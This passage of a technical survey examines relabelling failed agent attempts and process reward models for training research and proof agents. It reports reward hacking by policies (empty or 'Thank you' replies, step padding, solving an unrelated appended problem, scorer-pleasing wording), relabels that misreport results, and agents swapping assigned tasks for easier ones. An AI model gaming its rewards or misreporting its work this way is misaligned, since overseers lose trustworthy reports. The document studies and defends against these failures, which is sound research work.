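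Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a scorer that learns during training which problems actually help.

### Statements that do not say what was meant

No proof checker can detect a formal statement that misstates the intended mathematics. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions can never all hold. The total includes repeated faults because many of the versions overlap.

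Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so $2-3=0$ and $(2-3)+3=3$. A search could prove the second equation and a developer could correctly relabel it as a theorem, but an agent that reported it as ordinary arithmetic would be wrong. Training on many such by-products might teach the agent to look for and exploit these quirks in badly translated targets. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because every by-product that keeps them is vacuously true.

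The automatic checks look for unguarded subtraction, division by zero and impossible assumptions, but a statement can pass them and still not be the one the mathematician meant. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) generate statements that should or should not follow from the original wording, and others that should or should not imply it. They then test whether the formal version has the same logical relations to these statements. On their benchmark, this method caught 89.6% of unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones, while a language model used as a judge caught 63.3% of unfaithful translations. The method misses differences in convention that affect none of the test statements.

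Even at that accuracy, proofs of unfaithful translations could make up a large share of the apparent successes when real successes are rare. If 10% of the 625 targets were unfaithful, the method would miss six or seven of them, and translations that drop a condition or part of the conclusion can be much easier to prove than the original.

*M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating textbooks and papers into Lean, relies on human experts to approve the statements, because models that review each other's work can share the same errors. An expert could check 625 targets, but not 200,000 by-products. Checking matters less for by-products used only to train the prover, since each is at least a true formal statement. But before the agent presents one as a result in ordinary language, somebody needs to compare the wording with the formal statement.

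## Relabel failed agent runs and experiments

A checker can still confirm whatever a failed proof search did prove. A failed web task or experiment leaves only a log of actions, tool outputs and a final message, so a language model usually has to judge what the attempt achieved.

### Writing a task that the attempt satisfies

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applies Hindsight Experience Replay, the relabelling method from robotics, to agents that use websites and software tools. The pipeline works as follows:

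1. A filter discards crashes and attempts with serious faults, such as invented observations.
2. A language model (GPT-4o mini) lists what the attempt achieved, using only facts that appear in the tool outputs.
3. The same model reads this list and writes a new task that the attempt would satisfy perfectly. It sees the original task only as a guide to style.
4. A different model (Qwen2.5-72B) compares the new task with the full attempt and accepts or rejects it. The first model gets up to three tries.
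5. The agent in training learns to imitate the attempt when given the new task. It also learns to treat the attempt as a better response to the new task than to the original one.

Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts at WebArena, a set of tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and GitLab. The two models accepted new tasks for 71.5% of the failures. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 other WebArena tasks:

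| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failed attempts with their original tasks | 13.9% |
| Successful attempts only | 17.8% |
| Failed attempts paired with random tasks | 20.4% |
| Relabelled attempts, no confidence threshold | 22.3% |
| Relabelled attempts, full pipeline | 26.5% |

Relabelling improved scores by 8.7 points over training on successes alone, and three other models gained about as much. But pairing the failures with random tasks gave 2.6 points, so part of the benefit seems to come from the extra data and training rather than from correct goals. Repeating the process with failures from the improved model added only 1.4 points, and a third round added 0.3.

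Three annotators checked samples of the accepted pairs. They judged 4 of 137 invalid when two different models had to agree, and 10 of 169 when one model decided alone. Chance could explain that difference. Removing the confidence threshold raised the share of invalid pairs to 15%, a much clearer effect. The pipeline also has a fallback that can accept a new task on the first model's confidence alone, at a slightly lower threshold.

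At these rates, the developer with 9,990 failed attempts would get about 7,100 relabelled ones, of which about 200 would be wrong. The developer has only ten true successes, so there would be about 700 relabelled attempts for each one. Ding had about four for each real success, and in the robot experiments even nine to one was too many.

One of the published examples also contains an error that both models missed. The task was to find which of the user's open issues in a GitLab project had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, then filtered for recent updates and got 8. It reported that there were eight open issues, all recently updated, and so no stale ones. The three issues it had filtered out were apparently the correct answer. The new task asked for all open issues with their labels and dates, and both models accepted the attempt as a success, although its final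 message still reported eight open issues instead of 11.

The relabel had removed the hard part of the task. The same thing happened when an agent had to find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that had a vegan menu and stayed open late on Sundays. The relabeled task asked for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu and dropped the requirements for a Michelin star and late hours.

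### Learning only from the useful steps

In *Spinning Straw into Gold*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) relabel attempts continuously during training, in a method they call Hindsight Supervised Learning. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama agent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and used a 70-billion-parameter model to relabel its attempts. The agent makes 18 new attempts after each training step, and the algorithm keeps only the latest 100 relabelled examples, so the data stay close to what the current agent does.

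The relabeller lists every goal an attempt achieved, including extra goals in successful attempts. In one case, the agent had to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, but it put a mug in the fridge instead. The relabeller counted this attempt as a success at "put a mug in the fridge".

Such an attempt usually contains steps that did nothing for the new goal. The relabeller therefore marks each action as relevant or irrelevant, and the agent learns to produce only the relevant ones. The irrelevant actions stay visible in the record. The algorithm also samples some examples more often than others, with the weight

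$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{0.8} n$$

where $T$ is the number of actions in the attempt and $n$ the number of relevant ones. The first factor favors efficient attempts and the second favors harder goals, which take more steps. An attempt with 10 relevant actions out of 12 gets a weight of 8.6, one with 2 out of 2 gets 2.0, and one with 5 out of 20 gets 1.6.

These were the success rates in rooms that the agent had not seen in training, with two amounts of expert demonstrations:

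| Training | 800 demonstrations | Over 3,200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 55.2% | 78.4% |
| With relabelling | 83.6% | 97.8% |
| With relabelling, no masking | 58.2% | 90.3% |
| With relabelling, no reweighting | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Relabelling only the final goal of failed attempts | 67.9% | 70.2% |

An agent trained on 800 demonstrations with relabelling did better than one trained on four times as many without it. Most of that gain came from masking, because a weak agent wanders a lot and would otherwise learn to wander. The last row matters most for research agents. Relabelling only failures helped when demonstrations were scarce, but with the full set it did worse than no relabelling. Li and colleagues note that a stronger agent leaves fewer failures to relabel. That explains why relabelling would help less, but not why it made the agent worse.

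The gains were also much smaller where an attempt could achieve only one goal. On WebShop, a shopping simulation, the average score rose from 63.8 to 67.0.

Li and colleagues checked 200 relabelled examples by hand and found 180 correct. In one error, the agent had used the fridge to cool a tomato but never put the tomato inside, and the relabeller marked both steps as done. Still, judging an attempt was much easier than making one, since the 70-billion-parameter model used for relabelling solved only 21% of the tasks in unseen rooms when it acted as the agent.

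Easy goals were overrepresented despite the reweighting. The demonstrations contained about as many tasks that required placing one object as tasks that required placing two, but the relabelled data contained twice as many one-object tasks as two-object tasks. An agent that places two objects must first place one, so the easier goal turns up more often by accident. With 800 demonstrations, the agent always succeeded at placing one object but succeeded noticeably less often at placing two.

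The relabeller could choose from six kinds of household goal, but there is no such list for research goals. Li and colleagues also warn that in more realistic settings, the goals an agent reaches by accident may be worthless to the user or even malicious.

### Relabelled experience as notes

A developer can also give the agent written lessons from its relabelled attempts without changing its weights. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ECHO. After each attempt, the model names goals it could have reached and writes short instructions for each. If it already has instructions for a goal, it keeps the shorter version.

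One test of ECHO used GPT-4o in a text-based grid of four rooms, where the agent had to fetch one object after another. In one attempt the agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way, so ECHO stored directions to the star. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of an agent without memory. In a second test, where the agent questioned simulated colleagues, ECHO was less accurate than a method that had the model reflect on its mistakes.

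The agent had never picked up the star, so the stored instructions were a guess about what would have worked. When Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 such sets of instructions, it reached the goal with 34 of them, and only two of the six failures came from impossible steps. Such guesses are reasonable in a grid where objects don't move, but in research the same rewriting would produce instructions based on an experiment that nobody ran.

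*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write a new task that fits a failed attempt. Before learning from this task, the agent tries it from the start and a grader scores the result. About half of these new attempts succeed. A second model turns both successes and failures into short recipes, which the agent can look up later.

On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, the agent solved 53.3% of tasks without recipes, 56.8% with recipes from ordinary attempts, and 61.7% with recipes from both ordinary and relabelled attempts. BREW learned from only 20 training tasks, about ten of which it relabelled. The version with relabelling also had about ten more attempts to learn from, so its higher score may come from the new goals, the extra experience, or both.

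Notes have an advantage for research because a person can read, correct and delete them. But a wrong note can affect every later run that retrieves it.

### Keep the goal and rebuild the process

In *MemeMind*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach, keeping the original task and constructing a successful attempt at it from a known answer. The task is to explain memes about anime, comics and games, which often requires identifying a character or tracing a quotation.

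When all eight attempts to explain a meme fail, the system reads an expert's explanation, works out what evidence would support it, and runs text and image searches for that evidence. The new attempt counts only if a judge accepts the final explanation and a second check confirms that a real search result supports each claim. The system then turns the attempts into general guides for using each tool. At test time, the agent gets the guides but not the answers.

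On a scale from 0 to 15, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 8.55 with this method and 6.70 without the reconstruction. A 235-billion-parameter model gained less, going from 8.80 to 9.32. The reconstruction used extra computation, and the comparison did not control for it.

This avoids the drift towards easier tasks, because the hard task stays hard. But like hints taken from a reference solution, it needs a known answer. It also has a drawback for research, because the system starts from a conclusion and looks for supporting evidence. That is harmless when an expert has already confirmed what a meme means, but an agent that learned to do the same would be bad at finding out that a hypothesis is false.

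### A hypothesis written after the result

Relabelling works for proofs because a proof is equally valid whether or not the prover was trying to prove that theorem. Experiments are different because how strongly a result supports a hypothesis depends partly on how the researcher chose the hypothesis.

HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) means presenting a hypothesis that came from the data as if it had come first. Reito, Christensen and Overgaard (2026), in *HARKing, transparency, and honesty in reporting*, explain that significance tests assume the hypothesis existed before the test. If researchers look through many possible results and then write a hypothesis to match the most striking one, the p-value no longer means what readers think it does. Reito and colleagues regard data as a normal source of hypotheses, provided that researchers say openly that they found the hypothesis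 there.

Rosso, Herrera and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety*, found signs of HARKing across 206 studies that gave mice diazepam. The drug reduces anxiety at low doses and sedates at high ones, and the studies measured how much the mice explored. When exploration rose, the papers described diazepam as a standard anti-anxiety drug for 42 of the 46 results that came with a prediction. When it fell, they described it as a standard sedative for 35 of 42. The doses were comparable, and no study called its result unexpected.

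Researchers may also have left unwelcome results unpublished. Even if 30% did so, Rosso and colleagues estimate that about 72% of the predictions for one test and 51% for the other were written to fit the result. Diazepam was usually only a control in these studies, so the researchers may have taken less care over it than over their main claims.

A model that compared each paper's stated aim with its data would probably have accepted almost all of them, because the aims and results agree. AgentHER's second model makes the same kind of comparison. A lower error rate would not help, because the comparison doesn't test whether the hypothesis came before the result.

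### One subject out of ten

Suppose a developer asks an agent to show that training method A beats method B. The agent tests both on 2,000 questions, 200 in each of ten subjects, and both answer 70% correctly. In chemistry, A scores 76% and B 66%. A simple test of that gap alone gives a p-value of 0.027, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But if the methods were equally good in every subject, at least one of the ten subjects would show a gap this large about 24% of the time.

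A bad relabel would be "Show that method A helps in chemistry." The figures match the log, the task sounds natural, and the attempt appears to accomplish it, so both models in a pipeline like AgentHER's would probably accept it. If all 9,990 failed attempts were comparisons like this one, with no real difference between A and B in any subject, about 2,200 would contain a subject in which A beat B at the usual significance threshold. The developer would then train on about 2,200 false discoveries and ten true successes. The agent would also learn to search the subgroups whenever the main comparison fails and report the best one.

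A sound relabel would be "Measure method A against method B and report the results for all ten subjects." The right answer is that the methods did equally well overall and the gap in chemistry may be chance. A good report would also test whether the difference between the methods varies by subject. As *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out, a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ.

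The attempt satisfies this task only if its report covers every subject. If the agent reported only on chemistry, the developer can keep the experiment and mask the report, as Li and colleagues do with irrelevant actions. A model could also write a new report from the logs, which, unlike ECHO's rewriting, would not invent any steps.

Often the developer needs to change only a few words of the task. Replacing "show that A beats B" with "find out whether A beats B" turns the failed attempt into a valid negative result. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told AI agents to look for confirmation in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* and found that the wording can matter a lot.

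### Rules for relabelling research

The new task should state the question that the run answered, without giving the result. A useful test is whether somebody could have had a reason to write the task before seeing the results. "Measure A against B in ten subjects" passes this test, but "Show that A helps in chemistry" doesn't, because the only reason to single out chemistry is the result.

AgentHER makes this rule hard to follow because it gives the relabeller a summary of the outcome. A developer could instead show the relabeller the plan and the code but hide the results. None of the experiments above tried this. The relabeller would also need to know the order of the steps. Otherwise, an agent that analysed chemistry separately only after seeing the scores would appear to have planned to do so beforehand.

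The original goal should stay on record, with its verdict and the reason for changing it. The training example can show just the new task, but anyone who later counts successes needs to know that the agent first tried to show something else and failed. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that keeps such a record for each hypothesis, from proposal to verdict, and links every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. In its tests, every hypothesis that the agent initially gave a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have judged well or been reluctant to change its mind, and a complete record lets a person investigate which.

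A relabelled claim should never count as tested. The developer can treat the chemistry gap as a hypothesis, record a prediction, and then run a new experiment with new chemistry questions. Retrying the new task, as BREW does, is not enough if the agent uses the same data, because the same 2,000 answers will show the same gap every time. A note in a knowledge base should include a warning, for example "A scored higher in chemistry, one of ten subjects examined, not yet tested on new questions." Without the warning, an agent in a later run could retrieve the note and mistake a chance result for an established fact.

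### Learning to do an easier task

Relabelling might also teach an agent to swap its assigned task for an easier one. This is an inference from how the training data look; none of these experiments measured it.

In principle, relabelling shouldn't teach an agent to substitute easier work for the task it was given. A relabelled example pairs easy work with an easy task, so the agent should learn to do the easy work only when someone asks for it. Ding's pipeline reinforces this link by training the agent to treat the attempt as a better match for the new task than for the original, and removing that part lowered the score by 2.5 points. Agents trained on relabelled attempts also got better at ordinary tasks, so substitution can't have been the main effect.

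But the new and original tasks can be almost identical. In the GitLab example, the main difference is the condition that nobody had updated the issues for 30 days. If relabelling keeps deleting such conditions, the agent will rarely see one followed by work that meets it, and may come to treat difficult conditions as optional. With 7,100 relabelled attempts and ten real successes, it would have very few examples that teach it otherwise.

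The household experiment is compatible with this worry. The agent saw many examples of placing one object and did worse when it had to place two. The success rates alone don't show whether it stopped after the first object or failed in some other way.

A developer could measure substitution by writing an easier version of each hard task in a test set, with the difficult condition removed, and grading the agent's answers against both versions. An answer is a substitution if it passes only the easier version and the agent doesn't admit that it missed the condition. If substitutions become more common after training on relabelled attempts, the developer should use fewer relabelled attempts. They could also add examples that keep the original task in the input and end with an honest account of which conditions the agent failed to meet.

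## Reward the steps of an attempt

Process supervision scores each step of an attempt at the original task, whereas relabelling changes the task to fit what a failed attempt achieved. Sixteen failed attempts at a conjecture all get an outcome reward of 0, but if one contains nine sound steps and another only two, their step scores differ and the group produces an update.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, combine the two kinds of reward in a typical way. The advantage of turn $t$ in attempt $i$ is

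$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\, A_{i,t}^{\text{step}}$$

where $A_i^{\text{outcome}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage, $A_{i,t}^{\text{step}}$ compares the score of this turn with the scores of other attempts at the same turn, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the step scores. In an all-fail group the outcome term is zero, so the step scores supply the whole update. For the developer with 10,000 attempts, that would happen in 615 of the 625 groups. The step scorer would then have far more influence on the agent than the verifier.

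### Where step scores come from

A process reward model is a language model trained to judge steps, usually from human judgments, which take a lot of work to collect. PRM800K, the most widely used set, contains 800,000 judged steps but covers only 12,000 problems.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human judges with a 32-billion-parameter model that checked each solution 16 times, and labelled each step by majority vote. A process reward model trained on these labels scored 67.5 out of 100 on a test of finding the first error in a solution, compared with 66.4 for one trained on labels from a checker that could see the correct answer. Seeing the answer apparently hurt because the checker approved flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and rejected sound steps when it was wrong. This result is encouraging for open problems, which have no known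 answer.

The labels still contain many errors. When Rahman and colleagues judged 788 steps themselves, they agreed with the majority vote on 89% and with a single check on 76%. Even if the 89% agreement carried over from mathematics exercises to research, about ten labels in a 92-step attempt would be wrong.

Running code can also show whether an attempt has reached a milestone, such as loading the data or beating a baseline. Milestones are harder to fake than a model's approval, but someone has to know in advance which ones matter. A developer can instead have a grader read the whole argument before judging any of it. That grader can catch a proof that never reaches its conclusion, which a model scoring one step at a time may miss.

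### Add the scores or take the lowest

Suppose a scorer gives +1 to a good step and −1 to a wrong one, and a ten-step proof has nine good steps and a fatal error at step 6. The proof is worthless, but its total score is high:

| Proof | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, one fatal error | 8 | −1 |
| Ten steps, all correct | 10 | +1 |
| Three steps, all correct | 3 | +1 |

Adding the scores ranks the broken proof far above a correct three-step proof. It also rewards the error in step 6, because reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, which here comes to −1 + 4 = +3.

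Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the lowest score instead. Steps 1 to 6 each get −1, because the early steps led to the error, and steps 7 to 10 get 0, because nothing after the error can change the minimum. In practice they multiply each score $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With a small $T$ (0.1 in the paper), the fatal step gets nearly all the weight, so existing training code can add up the new scores and get about −1.

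They tested both versions on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. When they added the step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the average had dropped to about 30%. When they used the minimum step score, the model reached 49.3% from step scores alone, about the same as the 48.3% it reached with verified answers. On one benchmark, it matched the accuracy of the verified-answer run in about 30% as many training steps.

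The minimum step score suits proofs because one fatal error ruins a proof. It suits long experiments less well because an agent can crash a script at step 10, fix it at step 11 and finish with a sound result, but the minimum would still reflect the crash. Scoring mistakes also accumulate. If the scorer wrongly gave 1% of good steps the lowest score, about 60% of flawless 92-step attempts would get that score too.

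### How policies game step scores

The collapse at step 25 happened because the process reward model scored planning steps higher than the steps that carried out the plan. Adding the scores widened the gap, and the model learned to plan without solving anything.

Taking the minimum only delayed the gaming, and every run that relied on step scores alone eventually went wrong. In the 7-billion-parameter model's run, the true success rate dropped sharply at step 270 while the step reward kept rising. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right, so its scores for these harmless openings could not reflect the fact that no solution followed.

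Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw nearly the same failure with a different process reward model, also using the lowest score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The policy wrote only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mathematics and therefore no mathematical error. The same scorer had resisted a direct search for strings of words that would raise its scores on flawed solutions, so passing such a test does not make a scorer safe to train against.

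Policies can also exploit the number of steps. One reward that Rahman and colleagues tried gives 0.6 for a favorable verdict on the whole solution and up to 0.4 for the fraction of steps judged correct. The proof with nine good steps out of ten earns 0.36 for its steps. Splitting each good step in two raises this to 0.379, since 18 of 19 steps are now good, without improving the proof. If the other fifteen attempts in an all-fail group all score 0.36, even this small increase gives the padded proof as large an advantage under GRPO as a lone correct proof would get. In the actual training run, a problem that the model solved in 19 steps early on later took 39, with simple additions spread over several steps.

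Another of their rewards divided each step's score by the number of steps. This had the opposite effect, because the policy learned to put whole solutions into a single step, which earned the full score. Cheng and colleagues also saw solutions collapse to one step when the baseline they subtracted happened to penalize those with more steps.

In the most blatant exploit, the policy failed at its assigned task and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The scorer graded the solution to that problem instead. Training reward rose to a perfect 1.0 while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this with format rules that allow exactly one answer and nothing after it.

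With those rules and a reward based only on the process reward model's final verdict, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on verified answers. Such rules are easy to write for exercises with one boxed answer, but harder to write for research reports, which can contain any number of sound analyses unrelated to the question.

### Working hard without finishing

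The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the closest of these to a research agent's work. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model edited movie trailers. Over dozens of turns, it looked through footage, called editing tools and delivered a result. A language model scored each turn, and a different model helped grade the finished edits.

The step scores encouraged sensible habits: the agent looked at more images, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often. But it also made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 under outcome rewards alone, and 44.1% of its attempts were cut off at a budget limit, compared with 0.3%. The step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Checking one more clip is almost always reasonable, so a scorer that looks at one turn at a time is unlikely to mark down the hundredth check. A research agent could keep running control experiments in the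 same way.

Policies can also learn the style that a scorer likes. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, the competition that R1-Zero also attempted, with a process reward model as the only reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. They then had a language model rephrase the trained policy's answers to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics:

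| Answers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The same kind of rephrasing barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions, so the trained policy had apparently learned wording that raised this scorer's scores. The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning either, because almost all the answers were still wrong. It could come from elaborate but false mathematics that still scores well when reworded.

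The model in this experiment could almost never solve the problems honestly, which is an important similarity to the research setting. A developer can also easily copy the rephrasing test by rephrasing a few hundred attempts before and after training and seeing how much of the gain disappears.

### Mix in verified outcomes

Cheng and colleagues got their best results by adding verified answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems, chosen at random. The average rose from 49.3% to 53.3%, and training stayed stable, whereas the run with step scores alone had broken down. Two other models improved by 2 to 3 points over step scores alone.

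Almost all of the 4-point gain to 53.3% comes from the AMC 2023 competition, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, a difference of nine questions out of 40. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points, so the stability of the run is a more useful finding than the gain.

Even that depends on the balance between the rewards. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a mixed run, training collapsed at step 365, in the space of five updates. The model had begun to produce long, repetitive answers that the answer checker still accepted as correct. Treating repetitive answers as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

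Verifying a tenth of the tasks would also do very little for the research agent. Of the 62 groups verified out of 625, about one would contain a success. In the other 61, the outcomes could not counteract a bad step score. Mixing in verified outcomes works when the agent succeeds fairly often, so a developer whose agent has a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would first have to raise it, perhaps with hints or easier tasks.

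### Fade the step reward

Zhao and colleagues kept the step reward at full weight for the first 20 of 50 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten, and finished on outcomes alone. These were the results on films the agent had not seen in training:

| Training | Overall score | Longest tasks | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
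| Step reward at a fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Step reward faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

The agent kept most of the careful habits and nearly always finished. The benefit came mainly from the longest tasks, which took the untrained model 87 turns on average. Attempts at these tasks mixed good and bad turns more than attempts at shorter ones, so a single score for the whole attempt was a poor guide to which turns to repeat. On the shorter tasks, fading the step reward did about as well as leaving it out. The comparison seems to rest on one training run per method, so the overall difference of 0.034 is tentative, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference in attempts cut off, 44.1% versus 6.2%.

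For a research agent, the hard part is deciding when to fade the step reward. The trailer tasks gave partial credit for the finished edit, so the agent could still learn after the step reward was gone. An agent with a 0-or-1 verifier would again learn nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. The developer should therefore fade the step reward only once enough groups contain both successes and failures. If the agent never reaches that point, fading the step reward ends the training signal.

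### Gate the step reward on success

Gating means rewarding good steps only when the result is also good. Verma introduced it after a search agent learned to collect points for good conduct at the expense of correct answers. The agent earned points for a correct answer and extra points for conduct such as citing its sources and not repeating searches. Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the training score climbed to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Changing the weights of the extra points would not have solved the problem, because the agent could still have earned some combination of them without a correct answer.

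Verma's new reward multiplies the points for conduct by a gate that depends on correctness:

$$r = F + F\,\sigma(F)\cdot \text{conduct}, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

Here $F$ measures how well the words of the answer match the reference answer, from 0 to 1. The gate is 0 when nothing matches, 0.31 when $F$ is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that this stopped the hacking, since a wrong answer no longer received any reward for good conduct. The gate rises gradually with $F$, so a partly right answer still receives some of that reward. A hard gate, which switches from 0 to 1 at full correctness, would give it none.

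On a very hard task, though, any gate can bring back the problem step rewards were meant to solve. If the verifier returns only 0 or 1, the gate is closed for all 9,990 failed attempts. The nine good steps in a failed proof then get no reward, and 615 groups are all-fail again. Making the gate smooth doesn't help, because no result falls between 0 and 1. Verma recommends trying easier tasks, worked examples or partial credit before adding a gate.

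Another reward that Rahman and colleagues tested penalizes only the wrong steps of a rejected solution and rewards only the right steps of an accepted one, so the nine good steps in the example would not be penalized. It gave the best average of their step-based rewards on three benchmarks (44.0%, against 41.1% for the verdict alone), although it too led to padding unless they added a penalty for extra steps. But it has the same limit, because the overall verdicts determine whether steps are rewarded or penalized. If every attempt in a group gets the same verdict, no steps are rewarded or penalized.

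### Milestones for machine-learning experiments

Machine learning experiments have natural milestones, because code either runs or crashes and a model's score is a number. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents for competitions like those on Kaggle, a site that awards medals for the best predictive models. They generated 848 small practice tasks, most with 120 to 150 data points, which cut the average running time of the agent's code from 196 seconds to 14.

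The reward for an attempt is a sum of fixed amounts:

- 0.1 for using the required format for reasoning
- 0.3 for a valid submission
- 0.1 for beating the median score
- 0.2 for reaching the bronze level, and another 0.2 for silver
- 0.1 for gold

An entry that reaches bronze but not silver therefore gets 0.7. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained agents with a sparse reward of 0.1 for format and 0.9 for gold, under which the same entry would get 0.1. They tested both on 22 real competitions. The table gives the number of competitions, with the sparse reward first and the milestone reward second:

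| Result | 8B model | 14B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid submission | 13 → 14 | 17 → 17 | 19 → 22 |
| Above the median | 5 → 6 | 7 → 6 | 4 → 8 |
| Any medal | 3 → 5 | 4 → 5 | 3 → 6 |
| Gold medal | 2 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 3 |

The milestones clearly helped the largest model, and all three models won more medals. But the 14-billion-parameter model gained only one silver medal. Its counts of valid submissions and gold medals didn't change, and it beat the median in one fewer competition. The 8-billion-parameter model made valid submissions in 15 competitions before any of this training and in 14 after it, even though the training rewarded them. With only 22 competitions, differences of one or two mean little.

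Most of these milestones grade the final result more finely but don't measure the steps that led to it. They are hard to fake because the agent can't see the test answers, but a file of constant guesses in the right format still earns 0.4. That reward is useful for teaching an agent whose code always crashes to submit a valid file, but it gives an agent that never beats the median no incentive to do more.

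Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, reward an agent for how far a single program gets. The agent, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes a complete program for a Kaggle task. A frozen copy of the same model then inserts print statements that report when the program has imported its libraries, loaded the data, built a model, trained it and applied it to the test set. A program that fails completely gets −10, and each expected message in its output adds 0.1. A valid submission gets its true score instead, usually between −1 and 1.

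The large gap between these numbers ensures that a failed program with partial credit always scores below one that works. Even a program that reaches all five stages without a valid submission gets −9.5. Having a frozen copy write the messages also matters, because the model in training could learn to print "loaded data" without loading anything. It could in principle still put the expected words in its own program, so a developer should also give each message a random code that the agent can't predict.

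Average scores rose faster with the print statements in the three tasks for which Yang and colleagues show a comparison. On one of them, an image task where even loading the data was difficult, one run without the print statements never produced a valid solution. But they chose only tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid solution in 128 tries. The print statements made rare successes more common, but the study doesn't show whether they can lead to a first success on a task the model has never solved.

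Neither study covers what makes research difficult. Loading data and training a model are stages of nearly every machine-learning project, whether the idea behind it is good or bad. An agent could pass all of them while testing a hypothesis in a way that cannot refute it.

### A grader for proofs and a grader for the grader

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that rewards proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, without Lean or reference answers. DeepSeek trains a model to read an entire proof, list its faults and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. On this scale, the ten-step proof with one fatal error gets 0, however good its other nine steps are.

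Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs that a model had written for competition problems. The grader was then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward of $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is its own score and $s$ is the mathematician's. A grader can still get the full reward if it correctly gives a flawed proof 0 but invents the fault it reports.

To close it, DeepSeek trained a second grader to read the proof and the first grader's list of faults, and to judge whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek multiplied the first grader's reward by this judgment. The average quality of the first grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The second grader supplied those quality ratings, so they are weaker evidence than an expert's would be.

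The model that writes the proofs must also grade its own work. It adds a list of faults and a score to each proof, and gets the reward

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the model's own score, and $m$ is the second grader's judgment of the model's self-criticism. If $m$ is 1, the rewards are:

| Grader's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
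|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A correct proof earns the highest reward, but admitting a flaw always earns more than hiding it. The model therefore has a reason to look for faults and repair them before it submits a proof. It can also learn from a group in which every attempt fails. If the model claims a false proof is correct in fifteen attempts and admits the error in one, only that one gets a positive advantage.

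As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, and the grader needed new labeled examples. DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each new proof and counted a fault only if most runs of the second grader confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human labels entirely.

The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Because it wrote and checked many proofs per problem, we can't tell how much the training reward contributed. The results show that a trained grader can guide a model to rigorous proofs in ordinary language, at least on problems that somebody has already solved.

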